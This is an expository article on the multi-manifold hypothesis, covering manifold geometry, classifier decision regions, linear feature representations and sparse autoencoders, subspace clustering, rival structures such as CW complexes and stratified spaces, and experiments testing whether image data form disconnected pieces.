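# Multi-manifold models of input space and concept clusters in neural networks

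## Background: data points, manifolds, classifiers and features

According to the multi-manifold hypothesis, the inputs that artificial neural networks receive, such as photographs, fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible inputs. That part consists of many separate low-dimensional surfaces, each tied to a concept such as "cat" or "truck". A network that sorts inputs into categories would then place the boundaries between categories in the empty space between the surfaces. The hypothesis developed from the older manifold hypothesis, which holds that all the data lie on a single surface. Different versions of the multi-manifold hypothesis describe the data themselves, the way a trained network divides the input space, or the network's internal states.

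### Images as points

A digital image is a list of numbers. Color images in CIFAR-10, a standard photograph collection, are 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each of the 1,024 pixels has three numbers, for the strength of its red, green and blue, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 3,072 numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 axes, one per pixel value. Distances and straight lines work in this space much as they do in three dimensions. The input space of an image network is the whole space, which includes every possible combination of pixel values.

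Almost none of the input space consists of recognizable images. If each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, there are 256^3,072 possible images, a number with about 7,400 digits. An image picked at random looks like television static because its neighboring values are unrelated, while neighboring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar values. The chance that a random value lands within 10 of the value beside it is at most 21 in 256, or about 8%. A smooth stretch of sky requires a thousand such close values in a row, and the chance of that is below one in 10^1,000. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025), in *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, similarly note that a few points in the space of portraits are faces and most are meaningless noise. The straight line between two faces generally passes through implausible images, since its midpoint is a double exposure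 of both faces.

### A circle and a patch

A three-dimensional example is enough to define the terms. In it, a machine produces each data point by tossing a coin. On heads, it picks a random point on the circle x² + y² = 1 at height z = 0. On tails, it picks a random point on a gently curved square patch above the circle, made up of the points with x and y between −1 and 1 and z = 3 + x²/5.

The circle is a manifold of dimension 1 and the patch is a manifold of dimension 2. In general, a manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space near each of its points. More exactly, a small piece of the set around each point can be matched with a piece of flat d-dimensional space, point for point and continuously in both directions. For example, a short arc of the circle matches a stretch of straight line. A figure eight is not a manifold, because four arms meet at the crossing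 and no stretch of line looks like that. The patch with its rim included does not quite fit the definition, because a point on the rim has surface on only one side. The usual remedy is to call the patch without its rim the manifold, and then add the rim back by taking the closure, which is the set together with every point it comes arbitrarily close to.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the data. The circle has intrinsic dimension 1, even though it sits in three-dimensional space, because one can only move forward or back along it. One can also find the dimension from probabilities, which helps when one can't see the shape. The probability inside a small ball of radius r around a data point shrinks like r^d, where d is the dimension. Halving the radius halves this probability on the circle and quarters it on the patch. The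 dimension is therefore the limit, as r goes to zero, of the logarithm of this probability divided by the logarithm of r. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, call this limit the pointwise dimension, and it is what the common methods for estimating dimension from a finite sample are designed to estimate.

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all of its probability, where "closed" means that the set includes its own edges. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, use the bell curve to explain why the set must be closed. Under a bell curve, the number line still has probability 1 after any single point is removed. No point therefore belongs to every set of probability 1, and without the word "closed" the definition would give the empty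 set. Requiring a closed set makes the support the whole line, as it should be. The support of the coin-tossing machine's distribution is the circle together with the patch, including the patch's rim.

That support is disconnected. A set is connected if it does not split into separate parts, which for shapes like these means that a path within the set joins any two of its points. The circle and the patch are each connected, but no path within the support joins one to the other, so the support has two connected components. Connectedness here is a property of the distribution's support. Any finite dataset consists of isolated points, so a researcher has to infer whether they came from one piece or several.

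### The single-manifold hypothesis

In its classic form, the manifold hypothesis is that high-dimensional data such as images and text lie on or near a single manifold, whose intrinsic dimension is far smaller than the number of axes (for example, 30 rather than 3,072). Part of its appeal is intuitive. Christopher Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014) points to changes that turn one realistic image into another. As an object moves across the frame or gets larger, or as the light dims, the image traces a continuous curve through the input space. A modest number of such changes would produce a surface with correspondingly few dimensions.

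The more important reason concerns learning. A learner that can rely only on similar inputs having similar answers needs an example close to every input it may meet. If each axis is cut into ten intervals, a space with two axes has 100 cells to cover and a space with 3,072 axes has 10^3,072, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. If the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold, however, only the cells that the manifold passes through matter, and their number grows roughly like 10^d. Statisticians have proved results of this kind, in which the exponent is set by the intrinsic dimension if the data have low-dimensional structure and by the full number of axes otherwise. Brown and colleagues conclude that low intrinsic dimension is the most plausible explanation for the success of machine learning on such data.

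This argument infers the most likely cause of success, but low dimension alone cannot be the full explanation, because even thirty dimensions would mean something like 10^30 cells. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) proved that low dimension does not guarantee efficient learning. They constructed one-dimensional curves that wind through exponentially many corners of the input cube. On data from such curves, a broad family of algorithms, including the usual training methods, needs exponentially many steps to learn even the functions computed by networks with a single hidden layer.

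Learning can remain hard even when there is a limit on how sharply the manifold bends. Kiani and colleagues measure bending by the "reach", the largest distance within which every point of the surrounding space has a single nearest point on the manifold. The example circle has a reach of 1 because its center is equally far from every point on it. The hardness result still holds when a minimum reach is required, as long as that minimum grows more slowly than the square root of the number of axes. If the manifold's volume is also limited, a reasonable number of samples can cover it, and simple interpolation between examples is then enough. It is unclear whether real data meet that condition, and Kiani and colleagues cite some evidence that they may not. The success of neural networks thus supports a stronger but vaguer claim than low dimension alone: either the data are low-dimensional and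 also geometrically well-behaved, or the functions that people want to learn are simple in some further way.

Researchers also use the word "manifold" loosely here. Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein warn that the set of natural images is not guaranteed to be smooth, or even to have the same dimension everywhere. Brown and colleagues object to modeling data as a single manifold because a manifold has one dimension throughout, yet a handwritten 8 presumably takes more numbers to describe than a handwritten 1. They instead propose a union of separate manifolds that may differ in dimension. The circle and the patch are a simple example of such a union.

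### What a classifier does to the space

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one score for each class. In a neural network, this function has many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training gradually adjusts them until the scores agree with the labels on a set of examples. A final step called softmax usually turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of a class with score s is e^s divided by the sum of e^score over all classes. The largest share is the network's confidence.

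A very simple classifier can separate the circle from the patch. It gives "circle" a score of 0 everywhere and "patch" a score of 2z − 3. On the circle, where z = 0, the "patch" score is −3, so the confidence in "circle" is 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 95%. At the lowest points of the patch, the "patch" score is 3, so the confidence in "patch" is also about 95%. The scores are equal at height z = 1.5, so the horizontal plane at that height is the decision boundary. All the space below it is the decision region of "circle", and all the space above it is the decision region of "patch".

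The circle is one-dimensional and bounded, while the region classified as "circle" is three-dimensional and extends downward without limit. At z = −100, far from any data, the confidence in "circle" is practically 100%, higher than on the circle itself. A network's decision regions have the full dimension of the input space because its scores vary continuously, so a class that scores strictly highest at one point also scores highest at all nearby points. The data also don't determine a unique boundary, since any surface that passes between the circle and the patch, flat or crumpled, classifies every example correctly.

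### Layers and feature space

Networks compute their scores in stages, called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple function to each result. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. Each number in a layer's output belongs to one of its "neurons", and the full list for a given network input is that input's activation. The activation is again a point, this time in the layer's feature space, which has one axis per neuron.

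A layer with two neurons that compute ReLU(z − 1) and ReLU(x) separates the circle from the patch, because the first neuron outputs 0 at every point of the circle and at least 2 at every point of the patch. But the layer changes both shapes. It collapses the left half of the circle to a single point and folds the right half into a line segment. It also collapses the patch to a bent line, because neither neuron depends on y. The data's geometry in feature space can differ a good deal from its geometry in input space, so one has to study it separately.

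### Features as directions

The leading account of feature space is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who proposed that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. A "feature" here is, broadly, any concept or relation in an input that researchers try to measure or manipulate inside the network. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write the hypothesis as a formula for the activation f(x) of an input x:

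f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is a fixed direction, and each z(x) is the strength of one feature in the input x, such as how much a text is about cats. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. A headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon would involve features for tennis, each player, England and a decisive victory, and few others. The number of features M can far exceed the number of neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that M can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer must read each feature with a weighted sum.

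The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is surely true, but Lee and colleagues complain that it is almost impossible to refute. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to find the directions without labels. Its encoder takes an activation and computes a strength for each entry in a large dictionary, using a weighted sum followed by ReLU. Its decoder then approximates the activation by adding up the dictionary's directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training minimizes the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. A newer variant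 instead penalizes the number of active entries and gives each entry its own threshold, below which its strength is set to zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this variant to Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

The dictionaries have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 entries were active on an average token (a word or a fragment of one), and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But about 65% of the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens. Two training runs that differ only in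 their random starting point also don't find the same features. However, Peng and colleagues found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072 entries, so some of the directions are evidently stable. Still, a sparse autoencoder can only describe activations as sums of directions, so a decent reconstruction is weak evidence that the network itself works that way.

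### Classes and concepts

A class is a label in a dataset. CIFAR-10's makers chose ten classes, including "frog" and "airplane". A concept is a category or quantity that a person or a network uses, whether or not any dataset has a label for it. Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that activates on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. They had trained the autoencoder only on text, and nobody had supplied a label for the bridge. A concept can also be a quantity, such as a city's latitude.

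A network's concepts may differ from the ones an experimenter first thinks of. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. The researchers tried to predict the state of the board from weighted sums of the model's activations. They got 62% to 75% right when predicting whether a square held a black or a white piece, but 99% when predicting whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

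Classes can also match the structure of the data poorly. Brown and colleagues use class labels as a proxy for the connected components of the support, but they caution that the match is only approximate, because handwritten 1s and 7s may well belong to the same component.

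## What the multi-manifold hypothesis claims, and its rivals

The multi-manifold hypothesis combines five claims, and some can be true while others are false:

1. Low dimension: the data lie on or near sets whose intrinsic dimension is far below the number of axes.
2. Separation: these sets form disconnected pieces, with no data in between.
3. Matching: each piece corresponds to a concept, such as "cat".
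4. Boundaries: a trained network's decision boundaries run through the gaps between the pieces.
5. Feature space: the network's layers keep this division or make it sharper.

Low dimension, separation and matching are claims about the data alone. Data from the coin-tossing machine, which produces points on a circle or on a patch above it, satisfy low dimension and separation. Whether they satisfy matching depends on the labels. If points with x below 0 are labeled "left" and the others "right", each class contains half of the circle and half of the patch, so matching fails. An accurate boundary then has to cut across both pieces, so the boundary claim fails too. Two solid balls with a gap between them satisfy separation but not low dimension.

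Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) already distinguished some of these ideas in *Representation Learning*. They list low-dimensional manifolds and "natural clustering" as two different general assumptions about the world. Under natural clustering, different classes lie on separate manifolds, and a straight line between examples of two classes generally crosses a region of low density. This assumption combines matching with a weaker form of separation, since a low-density gap can still contain some data.

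Even with ideal data, a network can place its boundaries badly. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 94.78% of ordinary test images right. Its accuracy fell to 0% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, which is often too little for a person to notice. A boundary therefore passes very close to practically every image, instead of running near the middle of the gaps between classes.

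The feature-space claim depends partly on separation between manifolds. Each layer computes a continuous function, which maps connected sets to connected sets, so a network can't split one connected piece of data in two. It can, however, stretch a thin bridge within a piece until hardly any examples remain on a given length of it, and it can merge separate pieces. Schulte and Rügamer proved that ordinary layers also can't raise the pointwise dimension of the data, whether the data lie on one manifold or several. Such layers enlarge distances by at most a fixed factor, which is not enough to spread a curve into a surface.

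### The formal version

Brown and colleagues state the hypothesis as an assumption about the support of the data distribution P:

supp(P) = cl(M₁) ⊔ cl(M₂) ⊔ … ⊔ cl(M_L)

Here L is the number of pieces. Each M_ℓ is a connected manifold with its own dimension d(ℓ), "cl" stands for closure, and ⊔ is a union of sets that share no points. For the coin-tossing machine, L is 2, with d(1) = 1 for the circle and d(2) = 2 for the patch. The formula includes separation, and also low dimension if every d(ℓ) is small, but it includes nothing about concepts or networks.

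Brown and colleagues note that the formula differs formally from the ordinary manifold hypothesis only in allowing pieces of unequal dimension. A manifold need not be connected, because its definition concerns only a small neighborhood of each point, and a separate piece some distance away does not affect that neighborhood. Two separate circles are therefore a single one-dimensional manifold. If the ten digits lay on ten separate surfaces, all of dimension 12, their union would be one 12-dimensional manifold. The circle and the patch are not one manifold, because their dimensions differ.

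People who speak of "the data manifold" usually picture one connected surface. Brown and colleagues therefore compared generative models to test whether the data is disconnected, and estimated the dimension of each class to test whether dimension varies between classes. Evidence of disconnection counts against this picture but not against the formal manifold hypothesis.

The formula is also an idealization. Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026), in *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, write an observed data point as X = Y + ε, where Y lies exactly on the low-dimensional set and ε is bell-curve noise. A bell curve never reaches zero, so even the faintest noise of this kind gives X a positive density everywhere. The support of X is then the whole space, a single piece of full dimension, so the formula can be true only of Y. The formula also sets no minimum width for the gaps, and a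 gap much narrower than the noise would be very hard to detect.

### Origins in subspace clustering

The idea of several low-dimensional pieces comes from subspace clustering, which the computer vision researcher René Vidal helped to develop. A linear subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin. *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)* (2012) describes the problem as finding the number of subspaces, their dimensions and the points that belong to each, without knowing in advance which subspace any point came from. It illustrates this with a plane and a line in three-dimensional space, so the problem included subspaces of different dimensions from early on.

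Work on subspace clustering also linked subspaces to concepts. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, point out that photographs of one person's face under changing light lie in a low-dimensional subspace, as do images of one handwritten digit at different angles and thicknesses. Photographs of several people or images of several digits would then lie in a union of subspaces. *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (2011) likewise describes such unions as reflecting the categories the observations belong to.

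Elhamifar and Vidal's algorithm relies on the fact that a point in a subspace is a weighted sum of a few other points in the same subspace. For example, (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) lie on a horizontal line, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) lie on a diagonal one, and each point is a multiple of any other point on its line.

The algorithm first writes each point as a weighted sum of the others. There are infinitely many ways to do this, such as writing (1, 0) as ½(2, 0) + (1, 1) − ½(2, 2). The algorithm picks the weights whose absolute values have the smallest total. In this example the total is 2, but ⅓(3, 0) gives the same point with a total of ⅓. Adding diagonal points can't reduce the total, because their vertical contributions have to cancel, and then their horizontal contributions cancel too. By the same reasoning, (2, 0) becomes ⅔(3, 0), and (3, 0) becomes 1½(2, 0). Ideally the algorithm would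 minimize the number of nonzero weights, but that problem is intractable in general, so it minimizes the total of the absolute values, which also favors using few points.

Next, the algorithm divides each point's weights by the largest one, so that long and short vectors count equally. In the example, every nonzero weight becomes 1. The algorithm then builds a graph with one node per data point. The strength of the link between two nodes is the sum of the absolute weights that the two points have on each other. The link between (1, 0) and (3, 0) has strength 1, and the link between (2, 0) and (3, 0) has strength 2 because each point has a weight of 1 on the other. The diagonal points form an identical chain, and no link joins the two lines.

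The last step is to cut the graph. Here the graph already consists of two separate parts, so the algorithm recovers both the lines and their number. In real data, some weak links usually remain between subspaces, so the algorithm uses spectral clustering to cut the graph where the links are weak. Spectral clustering computes a few eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links and groups the nodes by their entries in these eigenvectors.

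Elhamifar and Vidal proved that the first step never mixes subspaces if the subspaces are independent, meaning that their dimensions add up to the dimension of the space they jointly span. The two lines are independent because they span a plane and 1 + 1 = 2. A third line in the same plane breaks the condition and can cause errors. If it contains the point (3, −3), then (3, 0) equals ½(3, 3) + ½(3, −3), for a total of 1, which is less than the 1½ needed using (2, 0). Scaling all points to length 1 beforehand fixes this case because the total is then 1 using a point on the correct line and about 1.41 using the two wrong lines. In higher dimensions, Elhamifar and Vidal's guarantee also requires large enough angles between the subspaces, relative to how well the points spread out within each one.

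This model contradicts the separation claim. All linear subspaces contain the origin, so their union is connected. Elhamifar and Vidal call subspaces "disjoint" if each pair intersects only at the origin. Two crossing lines, like a figure eight, do not form a manifold. The algorithm can link distant points on one line while ignoring close neighbors on the other, so it does not depend on gaps. Elhamifar and Vidal count this as a strength, since methods that rely on near neighbors make mistakes around crossings. But it also means that successful subspace clustering is not evidence of empty space between the clusters.

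The basic algorithm can fail even where there is a gap. The parallel lines x = −1 and x = +1 never meet, but each of them, together with the origin, spans the whole plane, so a method built for linear subspaces can't separate them. Elhamifar and Vidal fix this by requiring each point's weights to add up to 1. A point between two others on its own line is then a weighted average of them, which keeps the total absolute weight at its minimum of 1. No weighted average that includes a point from x = −1 can lie on x = +1.

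Some current work places the subspaces in feature space instead of input space. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026), each class lies near its own curved manifold in input space, and the training objective rewards the network for mapping each class to its own flat subspace at right angles to the others. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) adds that each class should spread out as much as possible within its subspace, so that the features keep the variety within the class. Because the designers build this division into the objective, a network that achieves it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce the same arrangement.

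### Rival structures

The simplest rival hypothesis is that all realistic inputs lie on one connected manifold, so a continuous path of realistic inputs joins any image of a cat to any image of a truck. This manifold has the same dimension everywhere and no gaps for class boundaries to run through.

Other rivals keep several pieces but allow them to touch. Wang and Wang (2024), in *CW Complex Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that each connected component of the data is a CW complex. This is a set built from cells, where a cell of dimension j matches the inside of a j-dimensional ball, and its boundary consists of cells of lower dimension. In a paper kite on a string, for example, the inside of the kite is a two-dimensional cell, its four edges and the string are one-dimensional cells, and the four corners and the free end of the string are zero-dimensional cells, or points. The kite is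 connected, but its dimension is two on the paper and one on the string.

Images can lose directions in the same way. Wang and Wang generate pictures of a rectangle and a disk, using one number to control the rectangle's size and position and another to control the disk's. The pictures normally form a two-dimensional set, but when the disk covers the rectangle, changes to the rectangle no longer affect the picture and the set narrows to a curve. Objects that leave the frame or shrink to a few pixels have a similar effect. Optional details, such as a beard in a portrait, add dimensions. Wang and Wang's measurements on photographs also suggest that dimension varies within a single class.

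A similar structure is the stratified space, which Martinez and colleagues define as a union of manifolds, called strata, that may differ in dimension and pass through one another. Points that belong to more than one stratum are singular. Two crossing lines illustrate this, though the definition requires bounded strata without edges, such as circles. A crossing reduces the reach to zero, because some points arbitrarily close to it are equally far from both lines. Theorems that require a positive reach, including much of the theory of learning on manifolds, then no longer apply directly. Martinez and colleagues restore some of them by treating a small region around the crossings separately.

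Some of the evidence for strata comes from language models. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, studied the vectors that four models assign to their tokens before any further processing. They counted how many tokens lie within distance r of a given token. On a manifold that does not bend too sharply, a plot of the logarithm of this count against the logarithm of r is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. All four models had tokens where the slope changed significantly. In GPT-2, the estimated dimensions clustered around at least three values.

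Sharp bending can also change the slope, so the test does not prove that singular points exist. Robinson and colleagues suggest that irregular tokens may be words with several meanings, but this fits poorly with their results for the model Pythia, where nearly all the irregular tokens are fragments with little meaning of their own. The findings concern vectors that a network has learned, so they are evidence about feature space, not about the data. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (2025) likewise applies stratified spaces to language-model embeddings.

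Stratified spaces are more general than unions of separate manifolds, which makes the stratified space hypothesis harder to refute. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) calls this hypothesis the most reasonable substitute for the manifold hypothesis. But it proves that a stratified space can reproduce fairly arbitrary curves of volume against radius, so almost any result of a test like Robinson and colleagues' would be compatible with some stratified space. The hypothesis is informative only if it specifies the strata, or at least where the dimension should change.

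The phrase "union of manifolds" can also have a looser meaning. *PepCompass* (Możejko, Bielecki et al., 2026) uses it for a map of peptides, short chains of amino acids. The method attaches a small manifold to every point of a generative model's internal space, with a dimension that depends on how many directions noticeably change the peptide there. These manifolds can overlap and need not correspond to concepts, so the method's success supports the claim that dimension varies, but not that the manifolds are separate or match concepts.

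The last rival hypothesis is that the input space is a product of independent factors. In a product, every value of one factor occurs with every value of the others, and the total dimension is the sum of the factors' dimensions. For example, a circle of hues combined with a range of sizes gives a cylinder. Bengio and colleagues list "multiple explanatory factors" as an assumption separate from natural clustering. They argue that a learner that assigns each input to one of N clusters needs a number of parameters proportional to N, while one that describes an input by several features at once can distinguish exponentially many regions with the same number of parameters, because it reuses each feature in many combinations.

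A product can also be a union of manifolds. Thirty yes-or-no factors, each with a gap between "yes" and "no", would give about a billion (2^30) separate pieces. Such data satisfy Brown and colleagues' formula, but each piece corresponds to a combination of concepts, and each concept is spread over about half a billion pieces. The dispute with the product view is mostly about whether each piece matches a single concept. In feature space, the product view leads to additive models, in which an activation is a sum of contributions from several manifolds.

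### Hard cases

A handwritten 4 with an open top becomes something like a 9 as the writer closes the gap. If people produce every stage of this change, however rarely, a path of real images joins the 4s to the 9s. Brown and colleagues expect the change from a 2 to an 8 to pass through images that are neither digit. They may well be right about 2 and 8 but wrong about 4 and 9, as they concede they may be about 1 and 7. The support of the data distribution doesn't depend on how common each image is, so a bridge containing one digit in a million connects the two classes as completely as one containing a tenth of them. A sparse bridge is still consistent with Bengio and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, which requires only low density between the classes. A single connected manifold can also include the bridge, but it does not explain why so few digits are on it. A CW complex can include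 the bridge as a thin strip between two larger cells.

If the bridge exists, the boundary between "4" and "9" has to cross it, so the boundary cuts through real data. The network's outputs can't settle whether the bridge exists. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022) describes a search for inputs for which a classifier assigns probability ½ to each of two chosen classes, but such a search can succeed whether or not anyone would ever write the digit it finds.

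A photograph of a dog beside a cat is a more serious problem for separation. Giving each combination of objects its own piece, such as "dog with cat", would require a huge number of pieces, since a thousand kinds of object form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. The "dog with cat" piece would also be connected to the dog and cat pieces. If the cat walks out of the frame, the photograph changes continuously into one of a dog alone, and if the dog leaves instead, into one of a cat alone. Dogs and cats are therefore in the same connected component of any collection that includes all these stages. Datasets with one label per image, such as CIFAR-10, mostly leave out such pictures, so evidence of gaps in them may not carry over to photographs taken in the street.

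The CW complex fits this case best. The dog and the cat each add their own directions of change, and the cat's directions disappear as it leaves the frame or passes behind the dog. A product explains why the two animals can vary separately, but it has to be extended to cover cases where one hides the other.

Color names divide a continuous range, with no natural gap between blue and green, although Bengio and colleagues suggest that people named categories because the data already had that structure. A dataset may still have gaps between colors, for example if its clothes come from a company that uses only a few dyes. *On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) assumes something similar when it gives blue shirts, red shirts, blue dresses and red dresses a manifold each. Adding purple shirts of every shade would join the two shirt manifolds. A more robust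 description would have one manifold for shirts and one for dresses, each a product of hue and other factors. The paper already treats each of its manifolds as a product, so the union and product views are easy to combine. But hue categories would still not correspond to separate manifolds, and any boundary between them would have to pass through data.

A concept with subtypes is easier to accommodate, usually by letting it correspond to several pieces. Jets and biplanes, for example, may form separate pieces even though both are airplanes. But if researchers can split a class as finely as they like after seeing the data, no result can count against the claim that concepts match pieces, so they have to identify the pieces without using the labels and then compare them with the labels. The formula also has only one level, because a connected component can't contain smaller components, whereas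 "airplane" contains "biplane". One could say that the pieces for jets and biplanes lie closer to each other than to the pieces for cats, but distance between pieces isn't part of the formal hypothesis.

Some subtypes that ordinary language treats as distinct are connected. For example, a beard can shrink to stubble and then to nothing. Wang and Wang's account of optional details suggests that portraits of bearded and clean-shaven faces would form one connected set, with more dimensions in the bearded part.

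## Whether image data falls into disconnected pieces

The main experimental evidence for the separation claim comes from Brown and colleagues (ICLR 2023), who tested it indirectly through a limitation of certain image generators.

### The argument

A generative model turns random noise into new data that resemble its training examples. Some, including many well-known image generators from before 2022, draw a point Z from a simple noise distribution, usually a bell curve in several dimensions, and output G(Z), where G is a neural network. Brown and colleagues proved that if G is continuous and the noise has connected support, the output also has connected support.

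If S is the support of the noise, its image G(S) is connected because G is continuous. But G(S) may not be closed, in which case it is not the support of the output. For example, G(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps the whole number line to the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, while the support of the output also includes 0 and 1. Most of the proof shows that the support is exactly the closure of G(S):

- The closure is a closed set that contains all the output's probability, and the support is the smallest such set, so the support lies inside the closure.
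- The noise points that G sends into the support form a closed set of probability 1, so they include all of S. The support therefore contains G(S) and, because it is closed, the closure as well.

Taking the closure of a connected set never disconnects it, so the support of the output is connected.

The support of a bell curve is the whole space, and the same is true of a mixture of several bell curves, however far apart their centers are. A single generator trained on the circle and the patch must therefore either miss one of them or produce some points in between. When Brown and colleagues trained a single generator on similar data, a square and a separate wavy curve, it joined the two shapes. A pair of generators, one for each shape, kept them apart.

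The connected components of real image data are unknown, so class labels have to stand in for them. Brown and colleagues argue that one can probably turn any handwritten 2 into any other 2 without passing through anything that isn't a 2. If the classes roughly match the components, one generator per class should do better than a single generator for all classes. They conclude that if it does, the "simplest explanation" is that the support of the data is disconnected.

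To make the comparison fair, Brown and colleagues gave every generator the same architecture and the same number of passes through its own data. A class with a tenth of the images takes a tenth of the training steps, so training ten class generators takes as much computation as training the single one. To produce an image, the system picks a class with probability proportional to its size and runs that class's generator. Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so the researchers also trained a set of generators on random groups of images. If extra weights caused an improvement, random groups should help as well.

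### The scores

The experiment measures quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. A pretrained image classifier computes activations for the real and generated images, and FID compares the mean and spread of the two sets of activations. If each activation were a single number, FID would be the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. FID does not measure whether any generated image lies in a gap between pieces.

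The generators are Wasserstein autoencoders. Each has an encoder that compresses an image to 20 numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Training also pushes the 20 numbers to look like random draws from a bell curve, so the decoder can turn new draws into new images. The table gives the means and standard errors of three runs. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes with only 500 training images each. The last column uses ten groups that a clustering algorithm found without labels.

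| Dataset | One generator | One per class | One per random group | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.1 ± 2.1 | 13.5 ± 0.2 | 23.7 ± 2.8 | 11.4 ± 0.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51.2 ± 2.4 | 36.8 ± 1.4 | 61.1 ± 3.6 | 35.3 ± 4.3 |
| SVHN | 89.8 ± 12.2 | 83.7 ± 15.2 | 77.6 ± 1.7 | 97.6 ± 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 ± 1.2 | 133.3 ± 0.5 | 154.7 ± 0.5 | 139.2 ± 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 ± 0.7 | 209.9 ± 3.5 | 146.5 ± 3.2 | 134.3 ± 1.8 |

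MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 fit the prediction. Splitting by class helps and splitting at random hurts, so the extra weights are not the reason.

On SVHN, random groups score best, but the standard errors of 12 and 15 are too large to rank the three methods, and the result is probably noise. When Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with variational autoencoders, a related type of generator, the SVHN scores came out in the expected order: 86.4 for classes, 93.2 for a single generator and 115.6 for random groups, with standard errors of 2 or less.

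CIFAR-100 is harder to explain away, since splitting by class makes the score much worse. Brown and colleagues suggest that each class has too few images. As evidence, they write that a single generator does better on CIFAR-100 when it also receives the class label, but their table shows a worse score with labels (206.0) than without (145.0). They have better support from another experiment, in which a second network learns the distribution of the autoencoder's codes and splitting by class improves the CIFAR-100 score from 204.0 to 189.5. The random groups still count against the explanation, because they scored 146.5 and were as small as the classes if there were a hundred of them, as replacing each class label with a random one implies.

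Clusters do better than classes on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and about equally well on Fashion-MNIST, but with variational autoencoders they do worse than classes on all five datasets. Brown and colleagues hoped that the clusters would approximate the connected components. Their clustering algorithm starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union has the smallest variance. Because it does not test for gaps between groups, it would split one large connected component into compact pieces as readily as it would separate disconnected components.

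They also tried single linkage, which repeatedly merges the two groups whose closest members are nearest to each other. If the gaps between ten pieces were wider than the spacing of the images within each piece, single linkage would recover the pieces exactly. Instead it produced groups of very unequal size, and generators trained on them did very poorly. A few unusual images can cause this, because single linkage splits them off first. The failure therefore does not show that there are no gaps, but it does suggest that ten well-separated pieces cannot be found simply from the distances between images.

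Newer models have surpassed all these scores. Bao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?*, reported an FID of 2.72 on CIFAR-10 without labels. They used a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. Compared with that result, a score of 147 mostly reflects the poor quality of images from a small autoencoder, and images that fall into gaps between classes probably contribute little to it.

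### Other reasons why splitting helps

The proposition concerns the exact support, and a generator can get the support wrong while fitting the data almost perfectly. Suppose the data consist of two numbers, −1 and 1, with equal probability, and the generator outputs −1 if the noise is below −1/k, 1 if it is above 1/k, and k times the noise in between. This function is continuous, so it produces every value from −1 to 1. But with standard normal noise, only about 8% of the outputs lie strictly between −1 and 1 if k is 10, and 0.8% if k is 100. To fit disconnected data closely, a continuous generator therefore has to be steep, and the fit suffers only to the extent that training fails to make the generator steep enough.

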